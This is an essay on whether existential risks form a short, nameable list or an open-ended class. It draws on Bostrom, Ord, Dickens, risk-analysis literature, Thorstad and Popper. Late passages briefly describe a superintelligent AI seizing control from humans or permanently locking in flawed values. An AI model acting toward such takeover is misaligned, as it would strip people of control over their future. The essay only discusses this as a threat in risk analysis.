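# Are irrecoverable risks a short list or an open-ended class?

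## What the question asks and why it matters

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers, risk analysts and research institutes have published lists of such risks, many of which include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impact and advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers disagree about how complete these lists are. If the lists cover nearly all of the danger, governments can build a defence against each entry. If the lists cover only a small part of it, those defences would leave most of the danger untouched, and protection would have to come from a more general ability to notice and respond to trouble.

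### What "irrecoverable" adds

The best-known definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He graded risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). An "endurable" disaster may do great damage, but the victims recover or find ways to cope. A "terminal" one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

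The second half of the definition includes disasters that leave people alive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives several examples: a nuclear war or pandemic after which a remnant lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support. Permanence is an awkward basis for a definition, because judging whether a loss is irrecoverable is always partly a forecast. As Greaves points out, someone who had just lived through such a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, since the regime might yet fall.

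The word "potential" is also open to dispute. *Democratising Risk* describes Bostrom's definition as techno-utopian and objects to treating failure to realise a hugely valuable long-term future as a catastrophe in itself. This objection affects what goes on the list, because Bostrom included a future in which technical progress stalls, and a reader who does not share his ideal might well remove it.

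An irrecoverable loss leaves no later chance to repair the damage or apply its lessons. Extinction leaves no one to learn from it, and people under a permanent dictatorship might understand what had gone wrong but be unable to act on it. Humanity has completed most of its other lists of dangers by learning from harm after it happened, and it cannot complete a list of irrecoverable risks that way.

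Commercial aviation is a good example of that method. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up in flight near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Engineers did not know why, so they modified the fleet in the areas they suspected, and the aircraft returned to service in late March, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. On April 8 another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators eventually traced the failures to metal fatigue in the pressure cabin, and Britain changed its airworthiness rules. From July 1956, fatigue tests had to include repeated loading of a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. The British aircraft industry never regained its lead, but Boeing and Douglas had by then built fail-safe features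 into the 707 and the DC-8, as *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* describes.

The American regulator later built a library around this habit. AIN's *FAA Doesn't Want Historical Accidents To Be Repeated* (2008) reported that it opened with 11 major accidents, that 40 more would follow, and that each entry set out the findings, the recommendations and any resulting rule changes. Worldwide, the risk of death fell roughly fortyfold, from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Flying keeps getting safer*. Better navigation and weather forecasting surely account for some of that fall. But the industry could add to its list of failures over time because it survived each crash.

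Bostrom argues that nobody can manage existential risks in this way because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people must anticipate new types of threat and act before the first instance. This is perhaps slightly too strong. The library's entries also record precursors, the signs that pointed to a coming accident, and people can likewise learn something about a disaster that has not happened from a contained epidemic or a nuclear false alarm. Such lessons require smaller events that resemble the large disaster, and somebody who recognises the resemblance.

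### How a danger can be missing from a list

Some dangers may already exist without anyone having noticed them. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) mentions a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox because someone had put it there. If anyone had asked him whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said of course not. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) raises the same possibility for civilisation, that people may already have the power to cause an existential catastrophe through a mechanism that nobody has listed.

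Other dangers depend on technology that does not exist yet. Nuclear weapons were in that position until scientists discovered fission in 1938. The distinction has practical consequences, as Dickens notes. More thought about possible sources of harm might reveal existing dangers that no one has noticed, but it would probably do little to predict dangers that depend on future inventions. Unnoticed existing dangers also raise the probability of catastrophe now, whereas dangers from future technology raise it over the coming century or beyond.

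A danger can also be an unknown mechanism within a known category. Nuclear weapons existed from 1945, and people soon worried that they might end the world. The idea of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail, dates only from 1982 and 1983. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Dickens quotes, thinks the lack of a known mechanism did not make the early fears misguided. That seems right, but a planner who knew only the general danger of nuclear war had no reason to prepare for years without crops. The Comet is a similar case. Metal fatigue was known before the crashes, according to Aerossurance, but engineers' tests had not shown them how it would bring down this aircraft.

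### Counting entries and measuring coverage

The number of irrecoverable risks depends on how finely someone divides the list, so counting them can't settle whether they form a short list or an open-ended class. "Engineered pandemic" can be one entry or thousands, one for every combination of pathogen, genetic alteration and method of release. Kaplan and Garrick met the same problem in nuclear engineering. They defined a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and then observed that their scenarios were themselves categories of scenarios. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of every kind and size, each with slightly different damage.

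Dickens tried to write a complete taxonomy of existential risks and gave up after about a dozen categories. Categories like "extinction via global loss of motivation to reproduce" were too vague to explain where the risk comes from or to support an estimate of its probability. Dickens concluded that a proper taxonomy would probably be too large to handle. So the same person can produce a short list or an endless one, and we can learn little about the world from either.

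A better measure is coverage, the share of total risk, by probability, that the dangers on a given list carry. Suppose a list has N entries that do not overlap, with probabilities p₁ to p_N of causing an existential catastrophe over some period, and let q stand for the probability of a catastrophe from anything else. Then

coverage = (p₁ + … + p_N) / (p₁ + … + p_N + q).

Suppose, for illustration, that named dangers contribute 8 percentage points and everything else contributes 2, so coverage is 80%. If engineered pandemics account for 3 of the 8 points, splitting them into a thousand entries averaging 0.003 points each leaves their sum at 3 and coverage at 80%.

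Coverage alone is too easy to achieve, however. A list whose only entry is "something destroys us" has coverage of 100%. Kaplan and Garrick came close to this when they answered a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of accidents at nuclear power plants. The critic objected that the true list of scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite, and that the worrying scenarios are those the analysts have not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added a category, "other", for every scenario not already listed. This makes the list logically complete, and the real gain is that the analyst must now estimate the probability of "other". But engineers cannot design a safeguard against "other", or against the entry "something unforeseen" that Bostrom placed in each class of his own list.

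The entries must therefore also be specific enough to build safeguards against. How specific depends on the safeguard. A vaccine may require knowledge of the particular virus. A good respirator works against almost anything that spreads through the air, including pathogens that nobody has made yet, so the single entry "airborne pandemic" is specific enough for stockpiling respirators. The short-list position amounts to the claim that some list has high coverage and is also specific in this sense. Showing that people can always think of more scenarios does not refute it, since those scenarios may add hardly any probability, or existing safeguards may already deal with them.

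### Unknown odds and unconceived dangers

Not knowing the probability of a danger is different from never having thought of it. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, as with dice or house fires, from uncertainty, where they cannot, because there are too few similar cases to calculate a frequency. The chance that a nuclear war would permanently end civilisation is uncertain in Knight's sense, but researchers can still argue about it, collect evidence on soot and crop yields, and press for smaller arsenals. They can do none of this for an unknown unknown, a danger that nobody has conceived of.

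In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction among the risks of AI systems. For risks that assessors are aware of but do not understand, they recommend scenario modelling and simulation. For risks that assessors are neither aware of nor understand, they recommend open-ended exploration of how systems fail, repeated assessment, and an ample buffer in the risk estimate to account for dangers the search will miss.

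The boundary between known and unknown risks is less sharp than these labels suggest, because somebody has usually thought of a danger before most people take it seriously. The EA Forum's *Unknown existential risk* notes that when Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, other nuclear scientists dismissed the possibility of getting energy from atoms. The first bombs followed just over a decade later. If only one physicist sees a danger and nobody believes him, people are not much more likely to build safeguards than if the danger were unknown.

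Dangers nobody has thought of can still have a probability as a group. Kaplan and Garrick, who use "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, propose to estimate the "other" category with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence is that no such scenario has occurred in all the years of operation so far, which is informative when many reactors have run for many years. This kind of evidence is much weaker for existential risk. A technology that does not exist yet has no operating record, and Bostrom warns against inferring from humanity's survival that humanity is hard to kill, since only survivors can look back.

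### What depends on the answer

The answer affects how to divide money and attention between targeted safeguards and general capacity. A targeted safeguard is a measure against one named danger, such as a telescope survey for asteroids and a means of deflecting them. General capacity is the knowledge, wealth, monitoring and institutions that help against many dangers, including unnamed ones. If targeted safeguards remove a fraction r of the risk from every named danger, total existential risk falls by r times coverage, the share of that total that comes from named dangers. When r is one half, the reduction is 45% if coverage is 90%, but only 10% if coverage is 20%. A general capacity programme that cost the same and cut the risk from every danger by a fifth would reduce the total by 20% at either level of coverage, so it would be the better purchase only when coverage is 20%.

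Kaplan and Garrick would disagree with part of this reasoning. They held that an incomplete risk analysis cannot count against building reactors, because the analysis of any alternative is incomplete too. Their argument applies to a choice between power sources but not to a choice between targeted safeguards and general capacity, because unlisted dangers reduce the value of targeted safeguards far more than that of general capacity.

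Low coverage would not settle how to spend the budget either. Dickens suspects that unknown risks may outweigh most known ones, and he thinks the most straightforward implication is to put relatively more effort into the general robustness of civilisation. He adds that this might not matter much in practice, since known risks look more tractable and the world already neglects them badly. In the terms used above, r may be large, but g, the fraction of all risk that general capacity removes, may be small or hard to estimate.

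Safeguards can also go in more than one place. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) describes two ways of finding scenarios. An analyst can start from an initiating event and follow its branches forward, or start from an end state and work back to whatever could lead there. Branches from different initiating events can reach the same end state, so a list of causes and a list of routes to disaster may differ greatly in length.

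These considerations lead to three views. The first is that the dangers are few and people can name them in advance, so a small set of targeted safeguards would deal with most of the risk. The second is that much of the danger lies in things nobody has yet conceived, so the dangers can't be listed in advance and general capacity should come first. The third is that the causes are many and partly unforeseeable, but they could lead to irrecoverable loss by only a few routes, few enough to identify and block.

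## The view that the dangers are few and can be named

The case for a short list rests on the claims that very few disasters are bad enough to be irrecoverable, that existing categories cover most of those few, and that new dangers of this kind will eventually stop appearing. It does not depend on anyone having foreseen every possible disaster. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of named dangers, provides some of the best material for this view, though Ord does not fully accept it. According to *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, he gives unforeseen dangers of human making a 1-in-30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century.

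### Few disasters pass the threshold

Most of history's worst disasters fell far short of being irrecoverable. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 3–6% of the world's population. These figures come from Ord's book, as reported in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with him (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Some frightening prospects are milder still. The book also includes an estimate that losing every honeybee and every other pollinator would reduce global crop production by 3 to 8 percent, which would cause hunger but would not endanger humanity.

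To cause extinction, a disaster has to reach people on every continent and leave no group able to rebuild. Ord explained in the interview how this requirement narrows the entries on his list. He had wondered whether greenhouse gas emissions could make Earth like Venus, evaporating the oceans and raising temperatures by hundreds of degrees, and he found a paper in *Nature* which concluded that no amount of carbon dioxide could do it. On pandemics, he pointed out that natural selection favours killing the host only when that helps the pathogen spread. He thinks even the strains that researchers deliberately make more infectious or more lethal are too similar to wild ones to kill everyone easily. He worries more about a military programme or a cult designing a disease for mass destruction.

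This way of removing candidates is not entirely reliable. In a less extreme version of the Venus scenario, called the "moist greenhouse", the planet might warm by about 40°C. Ord reports that scientists think this probably can't happen either, but they are less sure, and it is possible in some models. He found it "a bit alarming" that the reassurance about the Venus scenario did not extend to this one.

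Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk from natural dangers is low, even counting those nobody has discovered. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of destroying humanity in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance would be about 37%, roughly the point at which survival stops being surprising. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably lower than that. The calculation is the same whether the cause is an asteroid or something astronomers have never imagined. Bostrom's warning that only survivors can look back applies here too, so the result is less secure than the arithmetic suggests. But if it is even roughly right, the natural dangers missing from the list pose very little risk.

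Ord's list has nine entries. Three are natural: asteroids and comets, supervolcanic eruptions, and stellar explosions. Three are existing risks caused by human activity: nuclear weapons, climate change, and other environmental damage. He classes the last three as future risks: pandemics, unaligned artificial intelligence (AI that pursues goals in conflict with human interests), and "dystopian scenarios".

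A list made for the American government is much like Ord's. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required an assessment of such risks, and two federal agencies commissioned one from the research organisation RAND. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Ord's list includes all six and adds only stellar explosions, other environmental damage and dystopian scenarios.

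The threshold argument suggests that even a list of six hazards may be too long. In their summary of the worst consequences, Willis and colleagues mention human extinction only for nuclear war and large impacts from space. They mention human disempowerment for AI, and death, social disruption and damage to ecosystems for climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They estimate that a super-eruption happens about once every 15,000 years, and at that rate humanity has already lived through about thirteen.

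However, the agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it looks. Congress had already chosen the hazards, and the RAND researchers limited their literature review to those. They also drew on Bostrom and Ord in discussing definitions. So the overlap shows that a standard list is in circulation, not that two independent searches produced the same list. Willis and colleagues do not claim to have covered everything. Their methods chapter includes a table of options for managing severe solar storms, which are not among the six hazards, and their summary ends with a reference to other risks that might be "lurking in the shadows of society's collective ignorance".

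The main reply to the threshold argument is that extinction is only part of the definition. The Act defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction, but Willis and colleagues looked beyond the number of deaths to people's well-being and the stability of institutions. They had good reason to, since even "extinction" is open to interpretation. Some researchers count humanity as extinct once the population falls below 5,000. Philosophers also disagree about whether humanity would continue if a manipulative force deprived people of free will, or if people uploaded their minds to computers. Which dangers belong on the list depends on how these questions are answered.

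Permanent loss without extinction is also much harder to screen for. A physicist can calculate whether carbon dioxide could boil the oceans, but no comparable calculation shows whether a world government could make itself permanent, or which surveillance technology would let it. Ord's single entry for dystopian scenarios therefore covers an unknown number of outcomes. The argument from 2,000 centuries of survival is weaker here too, because it depends on the risk not having grown. A severe solar storm would have done little to a farming village in 1500, but it could damage the power grids that billions of people now depend on. Few people would expect that damage to be irrecoverable, but civilisation has depended on electricity for little more than a century, so its survival before then is little evidence about this kind of danger.

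Supporters of a short list have a fair answer to part of this. People who survive a disaster can try again, so a loss is permanent only if something prevents every later generation from recovering. That condition is also demanding, and the number of outcomes that meet it may well be small. But nobody can identify those outcomes with the confidence Ord had about Venus, because doing so would require forecasting politics over thousands of years.

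### Broad categories may already cover most of the space

A short list can cover dangers that nobody has foreseen if its categories are broad enough. In the comments on Dickens's essay, one reader suggested that few risks may be truly unknown, because some of Ord's categories are so broad that they cover much of the range of possible risks. A pathogen that nobody has designed yet would still fall under engineered pandemics, and an AI failure that nobody has imagined would fall under unaligned AI. Dickens considers a similar argument, that people have already discovered the most important dangers and are uncertain only about how each would lead to catastrophe. For instance, severe climate change might harm civilisation in ways that nobody expects, but it is already on the list.

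The obvious way to prove that the dangers are few would be to write a complete taxonomy of existential risks and show that the known risks fill every category. Dickens tried this but gave up. One of his categories was extinction through "molecules that bind to the molecules in cellular machinery, rendering them useless". It is easy to think of more entries like this one, but it doesn't specify whether the molecule comes from a laboratory, a factory or a microbe, how it reaches everyone, or how likely any of this is. Adding those details would split this entry, and every other, into many more.

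Dickens also objects that people kept discovering new existential risks throughout the past century. His abandoned taxonomy is weaker evidence, because it was one person's attempt, described in a footnote, and it can't show that the missing entries have much probability. It does suggest that nobody can demonstrate high coverage by working through all the possibilities. Someone who believes in a short list has to rely on a judgement about which possibilities are likely.

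The reader who made the point about broad categories also noted that a category may still contain risks nobody has thought of, such as new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. This matters less where a safeguard also works against unfamiliar variants, as a respirator does. The RAND assessment gives some idea of which headings are specific enough to be useful, because Willis and colleagues tried to list measures against every hazard. For asteroids they named early detection, deflection and evacuation, and for pandemics they named vaccination and faster development of treatments. For response and recovery after an AI catastrophe, they entered "not applicable" because they considered the pathways and outcomes too uncertain. The AI heading was still specific enough for them to find other measures, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions and the ability to roll systems back.

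In the Act, Congress asked about the "use and development of emerging technologies", a phrase broad enough to include almost any future invention. Willis and colleagues narrowed it to AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things), and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. Presumably nobody could have estimated the likelihood and consequences of emerging technologies in general. The narrower version excludes self-replicating nanotechnology, a danger that Dickens mentions as conceivable but not yet possible.

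Naming a specific danger does not guarantee a safeguard against it, either. Super-eruptions are well known, but Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent one. They could suggest only ways to limit the harm, such as warnings, evacuation and plans to replace lost resources. These measures would also help in many other disasters, including some that nobody has listed.

### Whether the list will eventually close

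Most of the dangers that worry Ord come from technology, so the list might stop growing if technology stopped advancing. Technological maturity is a hypothetical state in which people have attained nearly every capability that physics allows. Once they reached it, no new invention could bring a new danger.

A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes a version of this argument. The commenter gives some credence to the "technological completion conjecture", roughly the idea that continued research would eventually leave no technologies to discover, and to the further claim that there aren't "that many" left. The commenter would model the future as a sequence of discoveries, some dangerous and some protective. For each dangerous discovery, the model would estimate how well prepared the world was and how much surviving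 it would improve people's safety when the next one came. If the sequence is short, humanity has only a limited number of dangerous discoveries to survive.

Very little supports the claim that the sequence is short. Another participant agrees that technological growth probably has an upper limit, but calls its location "quite unclear" and says nobody knows how long it would take to reach. Someone who thinks knowledge can grow without limit would reject that premise. Ord himself told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw no "particular signs" that people were running out of new risks to discover.

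Even if inventions ran out, people might still discover new dangers, as they discovered nuclear winter without inventing a new weapon. People would also have to survive until then, and most of the danger might come earlier. A complete list of dangers would not make anyone safe either, because people would still have every dangerous technology on it.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk will remain high for some centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. He traces the hypothesis to the astronomer Carl Sagan. One reason Ord gives to expect the dangerous period to end is that nobody can survive high risk for long. At a 20% risk per century, humanity would have about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries. But this shows only that the period will end, possibly in catastrophe.

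Many philosophers believe that efforts to reduce extinction risk today are astronomically valuable. Thorstad asks how far the risk would later have to fall for this to be true. If each century of human life has value v and the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20%, that is only four centuries' worth of value, so there is not much future to protect if the risk stays that high. At 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand centuries' worth.

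Now suppose that the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S,

where S = v(1 − s)/s is the value of a future that begins after the danger has passed. The first term can never exceed v, so any very large value must come from the second. It shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer, because humanity becomes less likely to reach the end of it. The table below gives Thorstad's results for a one-tenth cut in this century's risk when r is 20%. The unit is the value of one century.

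| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The risk therefore has to fall soon and very far. A drop from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction, and Thorstad sees little reason to expect it. People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be much more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise.

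Thorstad considers several reasons why existential risk might fall instead. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds this idea short on detail and tries to supply some. If the world united under a single government, that government would be responsible for twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, so reducing existential risk might be about twenty times as important to it. That would be a large improvement, but far less than a factor of 2,000.

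In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, as a society gets richer, extra consumption matters less to it and survival matters more, so it moves workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions, the risk then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas pessimists blame technology. Safety research produces technology too. A method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it, and Ord and others think developing one would be a bad idea for this reason. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, which pessimists believe they have conspicuously failed to do so far.

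Other writers expect settling space to make humanity safer. Thorstad accepts that asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But travellers could carry an engineered disease between planets, and he doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had already taken control of Earth.

Some participants in the forum discussion think that Thorstad asks for too much. One points out that engineers routinely reduce the chance of failure by factors of thousands, and argues that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to break than an aeroplane. The comparison is weak because aircraft engineers learned from crashes, and nobody will be able to learn from extinction. The same commenter suggests that a larger population should be harder to wipe out, especially once parts of it are too far apart to affect one another. Thorstad replies that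 population growth alone probably won't change his results much, and that in most models humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk falls exponentially or faster. This is a little too strict, because the risks of all future centuries need only add up to a finite total. A risk proportional to 1/n² in century n would meet that condition, but one proportional to 1/n would not.

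Thorstad's argument is about the total amount of risk, so it can't settle how many dangers there are. The risk could stay high even if the list were complete, or fall while the list grew if protection grew faster. But his argument does make a closed list much less reassuring, because safeguards against even a fixed set of dangers would have to work in every century for as long as people kept the technology. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the combined risk would have to average less than about 1 in 14,000 per century. A forum *Summary* of another paper by Thorstad, on the mathematics of existential risk, makes the more general point that even a small cut in the risk over a very long period requires an enormous cut in the risk per century.

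Thorstad leaves open one way the list could close. The abstract of his 2022 forum post limits his conclusion to arguments "which do not appeal to AI". In a note in the later paper, he says he will not address the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks.

Dickens finds only one convincing reason to think that unknown risks might not matter much, and he is not confident about it. A superintelligent AI that was friendly to people might be able to deal with every human-made danger, and perhaps with some natural ones. Nobody would need to complete the list of risks, because the AI would find the missing entries. Dickens adds that humans control the world's resources because of their intelligence, so a more intelligent machine could take that control away. Most other technologies,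 including unknown ones, would arguably leave humans in charge. On this argument, AI matters far more than the other risks on the list, and if people handle it well, they need not worry much about the rest.

Dickens replies to both parts. Future technology might create dangers that not even a superintelligence could foresee or prevent, and there might be some consideration that nobody has thought of that matters even more than who controls the future. People would also have to build such a system safely first, and survive everything else in the meantime. If the system's values were slightly wrong, its permanent control of civilisation would itself be an irrecoverable loss.

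The argument also lends considerable support to the opposing view. A machine that can notice and handle unlisted dangers is a form of general capacity, far greater than any government has now. If such a machine is what makes humanity safe, targeted safeguards matter mainly because they help people survive long enough to build it.

A more modest version of the argument is that governments may take existential risk much more seriously by the time today's unimagined technologies arrive. According to Dickens, Ord has given this as his main reason for not assigning unknown risks a higher probability. Dickens thinks the expectation is reasonable but does not justify neglecting unknown risks, since work on them now could be the reason governments are ready later. Another commenter on the essay argues that there is less need to work on unknown dangers today if governments would improve anyway, but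 that if they will improve only because people are persuaded by arguments like Dickens's, ignoring those arguments would prevent the improvement.

### Ord's practical case for targeted work

Somebody who doubts all of these arguments might still choose to work on named dangers. The philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguished narrow interventions, which aim at specific effects on the long-term future, from broad ones, which rely on benefits that nobody can foresee in detail. *Broad vs. narrow interventions* collects several historical arguments for broad ones. Beckstead imagines a person in 1500 who reads about something like a telephone in a novel and wants people in the future to have it. Drafting designs would be pointless, but becoming a teacher or defending science from its enemies might help. Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman of the same period who wants to prevent the end of humanity.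 He would probably spend his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse instead of contributing to the economic and scientific growth that eventually produced vaccines and rockets.

Ord replies that comparisons with earlier centuries are misleading because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. Targeted work therefore has real targets that it lacked in 1500. The Englishman also thought his target, the Devil, was real, but he had much weaker evidence than we have for the danger of nuclear weapons, which have already destroyed two cities.

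Ord's other reply is that broad efforts receive, by his estimate, tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones. Humanity spends less than 0.001% of gross world product on targeted work against existential risk, according to an encyclopedia article on *The Precipice*. Ord concludes that even people who disagree, within reason, about the merits of the two approaches should put additional money into targeted work.

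The reasoning depends on diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on an approach buys the same amount of safety. The benefit of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to what people already spend. If broad work has 10,000 times as much money, it would have to be 10,000 times as effective per doubling before an extra dollar did as much good there. Even if named dangers accounted for only a fifth of all risk, the advantage of targeted work would fall by a factor of five, to about 2,000 to one. This is the least vulnerable of the arguments for concentrating on named dangers, because it would hold even if the list were badly incomplete.

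It is unclear, though, what Ord counts as broad in his comparison. Ten thousand times 0.001% of world output is 10% of world output. A total near that size must include much ordinary spending on areas such as schools, science and diplomacy, very little of which is chosen for its effect on existential risk. Ord's ratio is good evidence that another dollar of this general spending would do less than a dollar of targeted work. It is much weaker evidence against general measures chosen specifically to help humanity survive a catastrophe, because these may be just as short of money as targeted work.

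*A critique of The Precipice*, which four writers produced for a contest in criticising influential texts, argues for measures of this kind. They object that Ord's ranking of dangers omits unknown ones, and that he barely tries to estimate how easy each danger would be to reduce. They would protect the water, food, medicine and shelter that a small surviving population would need, and then the energy, building materials and stored knowledge needed for recovery. They acknowledge that this approach is "brutal", since it accepts the loss of part of the population if humanity survives. Once resilience reached an acceptable level, which they leave for others to determine, they would spend on specific dangers according to the best available estimates.

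## The view that the dangers cannot be listed in advance

People who hold the second view believe that no amount of study could find all the dangers missing from the list, which would strengthen the case for resilience. The worst dangers of the coming centuries may depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and nobody can describe a discovery before making it. The philosopher Karl Popper gave this idea its best-known form, although he was criticizing Marx's theory of history, not writing about extinction.

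### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his name for theories that claim to find laws of historical development and to foretell the next stage of history from them. He condensed his case against it into five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
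3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misguided.

The last two steps concern the social sciences, but the first three become an argument about existential risk if we replace "the course of history" with "the dangers that people will face". Step 1 is easy to accept in either version. McDonough (2021) gives the example of antibiotics in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, and nuclear fission is an equally good example for dangers.

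Step 2 is the important one, and Popper defends it briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), imagines a person in the Old Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the speaker describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents the wheel.

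Popper admitted that his short defence was not a proof. He offered a formal proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), which aims to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, if a machine could work out on Monday the answer it was due to reach on Friday, it would already have the answer on Monday. Popper thought the same holds for a society of predictors working together, so consulting more experts would not help.

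McDonough traces Popper's confidence in step 2 to his indeterminism. Popper thought the world is less like a clock, which runs predictably, than like a cloud, which keeps changing shape. But the argument about self-prediction doesn't need indeterminism, because even a perfectly regular machine cannot have an answer before working it out.

### How far the argument reaches

Popper said he had ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and that predictions of what will happen under stated conditions are still possible. Both limits on his conclusion help people who make lists. Whether an asteroid is on course to hit Earth does not depend on what anyone discovers, though our chance of deflecting it does. And many entries on lists of existential risks are conditional. An epidemiologist can say what would probably happen if somebody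 released a virus as contagious as measles and far more lethal, without predicting that anyone will.

People can also predict the kind of discovery others will make without knowing its details. MacIntyre's speaker could not describe the wheel without inventing it, but could have predicted that somebody would find a better way to move heavy loads. A biologist today can't describe the gene-editing methods of 2060 but can reasonably expect them to be cheaper and easier to use than today's. That is enough to justify listing engineered pandemics. Popper's argument is therefore much weaker against a claim to know the main categories of danger than against a claim to know every mechanism.

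The argument also gives no reason to think that the missing dangers carry much probability, since its logic would be the same if they made up half of all existential risk or a millionth of it. Nor does it show that surprises will be bad. McDonough illustrates step 3 with the economist Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon make mass starvation inevitable. Malthus was wrong because people later learned things he could not have predicted about growing food and managing land, and this knowledge removed a danger from the list.

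So Popper gives us good reason to think nobody could prove a list complete while knowledge is still growing. In the terms used earlier, nobody can prove that q, the probability of a catastrophe from something unlisted, is zero. But q could still be very small, and showing that it is large would take other evidence.

Some of that evidence might come from general patterns in how societies behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher Richard Hudelson contends that Popper never showed that there are no laws of social development, or that we could not know them. If historians established that states nearly always use a new weapon within fifty years of building it, we would know something about the danger from weapons nobody has thought of, even without knowing what they are.

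McDonough also argues that Marx, by publishing his account of the weaknesses of capitalism, gave capitalists a handbook for preventing the revolution he had predicted. People who publish lists of existential risks hope governments will use them in the same way. But if governments succeeded, the list would cover a smaller share of the remaining risk. If safeguards halved the risk from named dangers in the earlier example, from 8 percentage points to 4, while everything else still contributed 2, coverage would fall from 80% to 67%, even though nobody had discovered a new danger. The more successfully a society followed the first view, the more reason it would therefore have to adopt the second.

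### Deutsch on problems nobody foresees

The physicist David Deutsch, who draws heavily on Popper, applied this reasoning to survival. In the talk *Chemical scum that dream of distant quasars*, Deutsch (2005) argued that no precaution can avoid a problem that people do not yet foresee, so prevention is better than cure only when we know what to prevent. He compared relying only on prevention to a medical science that taught people how to avoid being punched on the nose and never looked for cures. He advised carving two sentences in stone: "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble".

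The second sentence depends on his view of physics. If the laws of nature do not forbid something, he argued, only a lack of knowledge can prevent people from doing it. His example was a cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system. Such a cube is dark, nearly empty and less than three degrees above absolute zero, but it contains about a million tons of matter, mostly hydrogen. People with the right knowledge could turn the hydrogen into other elements, use the energy this releases and build a space station for a colony of scientists. If people could live there, they could also live on a badly damaged Earth. He concluded that the limiting factor is knowledge, not resources.

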